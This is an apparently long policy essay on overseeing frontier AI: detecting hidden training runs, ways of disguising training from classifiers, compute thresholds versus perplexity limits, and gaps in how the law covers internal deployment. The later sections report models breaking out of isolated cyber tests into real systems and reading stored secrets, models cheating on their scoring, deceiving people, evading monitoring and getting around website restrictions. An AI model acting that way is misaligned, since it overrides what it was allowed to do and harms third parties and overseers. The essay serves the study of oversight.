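Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's ordinary status readings are enough to identify training. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. None of the readings exposes a model's weights or data. Their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as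 training.

They then invented disguises and improved the classifier against them over five rounds. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one of 20 families of disguise out of its training at a time, then tested it on that family. In 15 of the families, it detected at least 90 per cent of the disguised AI training. Accuracy on the hardest disguised workloads was between 43 and 87 per cent. The results are encouraging for cloud firms that want to check on their customers, but no experiment used more than eight data-centre chips, and a real run uses thousands.

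A data centre's owner may falsify its power readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) avoids this problem by putting a meter on the supply cable, outside the operator's control. The method tracks the rhythm of power use during training, even when the rhythm changes because a chip overheats or a network link is congested. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough. In five-minute windows, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of windows without a large run.

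At that false-alarm rate, a site doing only inference would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combine a whole day's readings and allow a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The best disguise they found could hide training in up to 73 per cent of windows, but the day's readings still revealed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. If the same increase applied to the 10²⁶ FLOP run, it would need 56,000 to 106,000 chips instead of 29,000, and the bigger site would be easier to see from above.

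However, all of the power data came from a simulation, so someone still has to test the meter on a real data centre. The meter also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle sets it off. In April 2026 Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, and no systematic test of classifiers against deliberate disguise. The two papers have begun to fill those gaps, in the laboratory and in simulation.

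This is difficult partly because training and inference overlap. In post-training, a model often writes many answers, which is inference, and then learns from the best ones. California and New York count reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so a monitor that recognised only the pattern of pre-training could miss compute that the law includes. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might oversee inference, adds that developers can get more capability from a finished model by running it for longer, which a count of training FLOP will not capture.

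### Hardware attestation

Attestation means that a chip produces a signed record of what it ran, which an outsider can check. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the features this requires. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip. At start-up, the chip checks that its basic software is genuine, and it can then sign a statement about its condition. In principle, a developer could use the same method to prove that a run stayed below a threshold, or that a model went through a particular safety test, without showing anyone the weights or the data.

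Ansari judges that this still needs research. The versions he reviewed didn't work across groups of chips, and a frontier run uses thousands of chips together. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into an older protected area of this kind in Intel processors. Chips that reliably count their own FLOP are a further step. The H100 has counters, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's software could tamper with them. By one estimate Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Even if work began now, they would not be widespread enough before 2032.

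Another approach is to check the training itself. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records the data used between them. A checker starts from one copy, repeats the training that followed and sees whether the result matches the next copy. In a version by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, each chip regularly stores a short digital fingerprint of the weights it holds, and inspectors compare the fingerprints on a sample of chips with the developer's declared training record.

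The sample can be small. Suppose 2 per cent of a site's chips took part in a secret run, which is the share that the 100-day run would occupy at Colossus 2. A random sample of 150 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. This calculation works only if the inspectors have a full list of the chips, which is one reason for wanting a registry, and if nobody has altered the fingerprints. To check the record, the inspectors would also need the developer's weights and data. Shavit suggests doing this on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, but no secure and efficient procedure exists yet.

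### Inspectors and rival states

Inspectors can count chips, trace cables, install meters and take hardware away for testing. Inspection is the most intrusive method, and a company or government may reasonably fear that inspectors will leave with its secrets. It is also the most familiar method. Ansari classes physical inspection as deployable now and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines visits with cameras, satellite images and accounts of nuclear material. Inspections take a lot of labour, and inspectors who visit in March can learn little about a training run in May. The most demanding proposals, with short-notice visits, destructive tests and continuous monitoring, are not yet practical.

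A domestic regulator can rely on courts, employees and company records. Rival states have much less evidence about each other's training runs, since each must assume that the other's government may be helping to hide them. Under the agreement Barnett describes, states would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres and let other countries verify what happens there. Each state would also have to show that it had no large stock of chips anywhere else, which is difficult if some are in military facilities that it won't open to foreigners. A developer might also make a run harder to find by dividing it among many small sites, at extra cost.

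Ansari observes that the tools such an agreement would most need, on-chip metering and proof of training, are among the least developed. He thinks the right standard is hardware that shows signs of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because no device will resist a determined state forever. Kimpson and colleagues' approach is attractive for this purpose, if it works beyond simulation, because a power meter outside the building would not depend on the operator's hardware.

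If neither side trusts the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is for states to switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. This requires no new technology, but it would stop the chips from serving customers as well as from training models, so the countries would lose the income from inference.

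## Does training compute show which models are dangerous?

Laws with compute thresholds treat the size of a training run as a sign of danger, on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more capable and that more capable models can do more harm. That was a reasonable approximation when lawmakers chose the thresholds, but it has since become less reliable.

### The case for a first filter

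Developers can estimate a training run's compute in advance, so an overseer can act on the figure before the model exists. Engineers who calculate it independently should get similar answers, even though experts may well disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

Compute has also tracked general capability. Ansari cites figures showing that the training compute of leading systems doubled about every six months for 13 years, growing 350 million times in all, and AI systems became far more capable over the same period. For models built in the same way, the relation is regular enough to write down. A model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, predicts text with an average error, called its loss, of about:

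loss ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to small training runs. Adding parameters or data reduces the loss but requires more compute.

A high threshold also spares small developers. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million and one of 10²⁵ about $14 million, so no university or start-up will reach either level by accident.

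Most supporters of compute thresholds want them only as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that figure. *Beyond Training* accepts thresholds as a useful pre-screen and reports that even researchers sympathetic to them also want capability tests and monitoring after release.

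### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues that compute thresholds are short-sighted. Her reason, as *Beyond Training* summarises it, is that the relation between training compute and risk changes over time, and more compute doesn't always bring more risk. A model's abilities also depend on how people run it after training.

Recent evidence supports her. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases far less. These included models that advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. California and New York chose 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for identifying the most advanced models. Both states add later fine-tuning to the total, so some of these Claude models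 may still exceed it, but a threshold that could miss several of the world's best models is a poor way to identify them. The EU's lower threshold would probably catch more of them.

### Better algorithms

Thresholds can also cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which did better than Llama on most standard tests. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of Llama's figure and well below the threshold.

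Researchers call this algorithmic progress: the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls as methods improve. If it falls by a factor r each year, the time for it to fall from C₁ to C₂ is:

years = log(C₁ ÷ C₂) ÷ log(r)

With r = 3, the compute needed for a capability falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.1 years, and with r = 60 it does so in under seven months. A single server with eight H100s can do about 10²³ FLOP in a year at the speed Meta achieved. The last column below shows when one such server could train the model in a year.

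| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | From 10²⁶ to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 6.7 months | 1.7 years |

These rates span the published estimates, and nobody knows whether any of them would hold steady down to a single server.

The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. They used a version of the loss formula in which each parameter and each token becomes more useful at a constant yearly rate, and fitted that rate to the data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, includes two similar figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 times a year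 from the falling prices of open-weight models.

The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a trend line to the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. By its estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

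The high and low estimates measure different things over different years. The high estimate may be inflated, because newer models are more likely to have trained on material resembling the tests, and many reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. But the low estimate leaves out post-training, the source of much recent improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Companies with better methods may also choose to train bigger models, which makes it hard to tell which produced the gain.

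Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gain comes from better data rather than new algorithms. Some of that data may be the output of stronger models. If so, models trained with little compute improve partly because someone else has already used much more compute to train a stronger one, and their progress would slow if the strongest models stopped improving.

Even the slow rate is a problem for a law meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger. President Biden's order set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the same capability would now need only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also below the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ because the largest runs keep growing and a fixed threshold covers more developers every year. They are right if the aim is to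 watch the few most advanced models. But if the aim is to catch every model that could, say, help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall over time, and it will eventually cover small companies and universities. The EU's act allows the Commission to change the threshold but has no formula for doing so.

### Could a cap on compute slow the algorithms?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so limiting compute might also slow the progress that makes compute thresholds less effective. To examine this, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

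Some of the most important ideas took very little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could now do that in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still required a lot of hardware, because showing that they worked meant running them across many chips at once.

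Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that only very tight restrictions would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

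The count leaves out failed experiments, unpublished work inside companies and everything in post-training, so these discoveries took more compute than it shows, perhaps much more. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so a cap might have blocked even fewer ideas than the count suggests.

The compute used per innovation also grew about 2.5 times a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might have some effect. But 1,000 H100s is a small cluster by industry standards, and a government would have to police many more clusters of that size than it would under today's thresholds. Barnett has since argued that an agreement to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need restrictions on the research itself, which are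 harder to verify than a count of chips.

### Capability from other sources

A finished model can get better results by reasoning for longer, or by sampling many answers and keeping the best, while using little compute relative to training. If Llama 3.1 405B makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and writes 100,000 tokens each time, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, it uses about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or two millionths of the compute Meta used to train it. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability which would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute when answering. In this illustrative example, a model could be trained with a hundredth of the threshold compute and still have the capabilities the threshold is meant to catch. If reaching a dangerous level takes a very large amount of inference, however, the user would need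 a big cluster, and Barnett notes that such clusters might already be monitored.

Distillation has the same effect on a threshold, because the smaller model gains abilities that somebody else's compute produced. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of a stronger model's answers takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about a day and a half on one H100. The smaller model can then come close to the stronger one on a particular kind of task, though it won't match it in everything.

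Fine-tuning can add an ability or remove a safeguard with very little compute. A threshold covers the original model if its training used enough compute, but the model's FLOP count barely changes when someone alters its behaviour this way. California and New York count fine-tuning towards the total, but this makes little difference when it adds a millionth of the threshold.

Some models are dangerous because they are good at one thing. In 2021, as an experiment, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used its drug-design software to look for toxic molecules. In less than six hours on the company's own server, the software generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made the molecules, which would have been harder than designing them. Still, the system would have fallen far below any general compute threshold. Biden's order tried to address this problem with a separate threshold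 of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but this approach helps only in fields that lawmakers already know could be dangerous.

### Measuring perplexity instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over all n tokens:

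log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p

This is the loss from the scaling formula, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Measuring perplexity instead of compute partly solves the problem of better algorithms. If a company learns to train the same model with half the compute, the model's FLOP count halves but its perplexity stays the same. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

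*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times faster. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this possible but unlikely.

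On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a shared measure. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

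Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code by being rewarded for success.

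OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a log-perplexity of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability, according to *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's reply. GPT-4.5 has a lower log-perplexity, 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule against models with a log-perplexity below 0.88 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

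A limit on perplexity would also change what companies do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concerns that companies could use the delay to find better ways of training models, and that they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. A model trained for rewards can learn to cheat the scoring. 极客慢生活 recounts Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

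Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year when perplexity was held constant, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A cap would thus at most halve the speed of progress, leaving 52 per cent of it, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, and companies under a cap might well find more gains elsewhere than they do now. Halving the speed of progress could still be useful, depending on what the overseer does with the extra time.

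Companies could also cheat. Perplexity becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a token that then appears. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z would therefore have the worst possible score but could still be extremely capable. An inspector would spot that trick at once, but there may be subtler ones. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their raw perplexity figures hard to compare. A common limit would need the same secret test text for everyone, a score that doesn't depend on how the text is divided, and an outsider with access to each model before post-training.

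### Which triggers work before training?

Perplexity at least gives some advance warning, because a developer can forecast it from small runs and measure it during pre-training. Most other alternatives to compute give advance warning only if they are based on features of the company rather than the model.

| Trigger | When an overseer can first apply it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the developer's plans | Efficient, distilled and narrow models |
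| Developer's size or spending | Before training | Small companies that build on others' models |
| Perplexity | As a forecast before training, then as a measurement during it | Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| Tested capabilities | Once there is a model to test, even a partly trained one | Abilities that nobody tested for |
| Number of users | After release | Internal use, and rare but severe misuse |

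Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring danger, and they pick up gains from every source, including better algorithms and distillation. But they can't be run until the model exists, and by then someone could steal or misuse it. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities and nobody has a reliable way to turn a score into a level of risk.

The number of users measures how widely a model's faults would spread. The EU's act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission can weigh this, among other criteria, when it designates a model below the compute threshold. Counting users makes sense for harms such as bias or bad medical advice, which grow with the number of people exposed. It is much less useful for weapons, where one user may be enough to cause the harm.

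Lawmakers already use the developer's size alongside compute. California's revenue test reserves the heavier duties for large companies, and an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Spending is probably a better measure than revenue, since a well-funded laboratory can train an advanced model before it earns anything. A trigger based on a company's total spending on AI would still cover Anthropic when it trains a leading model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would not cover a ten-person firm that distils that model a few months later.

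## What needs watching between training and release?

A developer can keep a finished model to itself for months or never release it, and the strongest models often spend some time unreleased. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its latest public one, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). Anthropic routinely tests research prototypes, and it had no plans for a general release of the one it was testing that summer. Anyone who judged these companies by their products would have been looking at older models.

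### Models at work inside the company

Developers use their own models to write code and do research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

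Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why a model can be riskier inside the company than after release. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. They may also connect it to the company's code, private data and other AI systems, and some internal systems can launch training runs. A customer's chatbot has none of these permissions. Internal use also affects what the company can sell later and how soon, so an overseer who waits until release sees the results of decisions made long before.

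An unreleased model can also be a target for theft. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Mythos, one of the company's most powerful models, as capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. From April, the company cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights and customer data, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Kwon and Casper point out that competition usually discourages strong protection, because it is expensive and slows people down.

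### Incidents during testing

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on a cyber skills test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

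Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing partner had left them connected. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic and its partner noticed nothing until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. A wider search brought the total to four incidents, all in the same partner's evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

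Anthropic at first considered these mainly operational failures, because the models had false information about where they were. The false information explains only part of what happened, since an older model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the newest one stopped. A month later, Anthropic also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

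It suspects that training contributed to this behaviour, because reinforcement learning rewards cheating when a task is badly built. In April, Anthropic froze its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It later trained a model on 80 tasks it knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own scoring. Anthropic's ordinary models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations. An outsider who tests only the finished model may not find the faulty tasks, so there is a case for inspecting the training process too.

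Models also caused problems in everyday use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, describes Claude getting around restrictions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and submitting a sensitive form. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

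### What the laws cover

Kwon and Casper compared how four laws and bills treat internal use and found three gaps: the scope is unclear, reporting schedules don't suit models that change constantly, and regulators can't find out which internal models exist.

| Law or bill | How it reaches internal use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A system counts as "put into service" when a company supplies it for its own use | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market, and the developer judges which changes require a new assessment |
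| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send regulators summaries every three months | Neither law defines "extensively", and the summaries come without the test data |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from 2025 | Officials could demand code, training data and weights from developers of advanced models | The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody |

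Reports on internal models are hard to schedule because the models have no release dates. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it and connect it to new tools every day in February. If the company counts each change as minor, it has nothing to report until the next summary, even though the model may be considerably more capable by then.

A regulator also can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. Officials need facts about a company's compute or its models' abilities to show that the law covers it, but they can demand those facts only from companies they already know are covered. New York's registration requirement will identify the companies but not their internal models.

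Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without choosing one. A law could base a company's duties on what its model does, such as work the company relies on, or on the model's access to sensitive systems. Duties could instead begin once the company has used a certain amount of inference compute on the model, which is easier to check but a poorer guide to risk. Companies could also keep auditable logs, admit inspectors and hand over the data behind their summaries. Possible penalties include fines scaled to revenue and a ban on outside release until the company complies internally. Kwon and Casper also consider whistleblower protection essential.

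The European Commission may soon test how far its powers reach. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this testing outside the AI Act. The act excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service, which seems to cover a trial of an unreleased model in a sealed environment. Kwon and Casper read the exemption narrowly, as covering work that precedes any deployment, including deployment inside the company. On that reading, it would not cover a model that staff already rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public at the time of the Hugging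 Face incident, so the exemption is harder to claim for it than for the unreleased model that was also involved. If the lawyers are right about the unreleased model, the EU has little power over the stage at which this harm occurred.

### What a capability evaluation can show

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks and score the results. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, for example, the model may use any method to find secret information hidden on another machine in a simulated network. Testers usually remove filters and other safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. Removing them makes the results more informative but also makes the test more dangerous.

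If the model succeeds without cheating, it has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might succeed on another attempt or with better tools. If it succeeds with probability p each time, then over n independent attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task once in 200 attempts on average has a 95 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. Over 1,000 attempts, it has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If 300 attempts all fail, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 1 per cent, but only for that task, with those tools and instructions. The result may change if someone later gives the model better software.

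Evaluators therefore need enough access to find out what the model can do, including many attempts and a version without safeguards. They also need the transcripts, because a score alone wouldn't have revealed that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on their test.

The timing of tests matters as much as access. In January 2025 METR argued that testing a model shortly before release does not manage risk adequately, because the model can be dangerous earlier. By then, staff may have used the model for months, or a thief may have copied it. Testing before wide internal use, and again after major changes, would cover more of that period. But even early tests need a secure environment, as the summer's incidents showed.

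### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best public example of what an outside evaluator can learn with internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI.

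METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

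METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so an overseer who counted only chips and FLOP would have missed the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

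*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an interview with a researcher who used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and who could now try far more of them. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its own estimate for the company's progress was far lower. Individual work can speed up more than company progress does, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait weeks for the training run.

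METR could also compare what Anthropic wrote in private with what it told the public. In August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two in the public version of its risk report. In the private version, it said it was plausible that the speed-up was above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was more certain than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

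The public can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask for or receive the chance to try the unreleased models.

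Redactions mattered less earlier in the year, when METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that, apart from exceptions it noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since rivals would especially want evidence of how a company speeds up its research.

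An outside review can be useful even when it agrees with the company's conclusion. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of a model automating research with catastrophic results was very low, but judged that the evidence in the report did not establish this. The reviewers found, among other problems, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

### Who the evaluator depends on

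METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, but it got free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A more serious weakness is that Anthropic could refuse requests for information and does not have to invite METR back. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

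Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that an investigation by the company had concluded that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

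Both sides could be describing the same conduct, and the public evidence doesn't show whether the researchers went beyond what OpenAI had authorised. A company must be able to enforce confidentiality, and OpenAI has let METR examine sensitive systems. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses. But whoever is right about the dismissals, employees elsewhere in the industry may now say less to evaluators. California's whistleblower protection for AI staff would help little, because it doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

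Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes embedding evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. This would be a real improvement, but it would still be voluntary. Kwon and Casper point to the contrast with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

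### Trade secrets and lost time

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic said it made redactions to avoid helping other companies go faster. Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The argument is partly about safety, since publishing how to speed up AI research would also help less careful developers.

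It is a stronger argument against publication than against inspection, because METR saw the evidence without publishing it. A government could arrange similar inspections, with legal powers that METR lacks. Kwon and Casper observe that this would require secure facilities, expert staff and protection from disclosure under transparency laws, all of which have precedents in the regulation of banks, nuclear plants and medicines. But each additional inspector is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

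How much time oversight takes depends on what the overseer demands. METR's assessment took about half a person-year of METR staff time, plus the interviews and whatever time Anthropic spent preparing data. Stopping work delays a company far more. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks and suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. A company that does this alone may fall behind its rivals, and Anthropic would prefer a mechanism that slows everyone together.

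A rule requiring permission for every new internal use could routinely cause that kind of delay, and Kwon and Casper warn that overly strict rules could discourage legitimate experiments. Keeping logs and letting inspectors read them would interrupt research much less. Anthropic had kept transcripts of the April break-ins for three months before anyone searched them, and it found all three incidents within two days of starting to look.

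## Can a government test or stop a model at release?

When a developer is ready to release a model, testers can measure what the model does. In most cases only the developer has copies at that point, so a government that objects has to deal with only one company.

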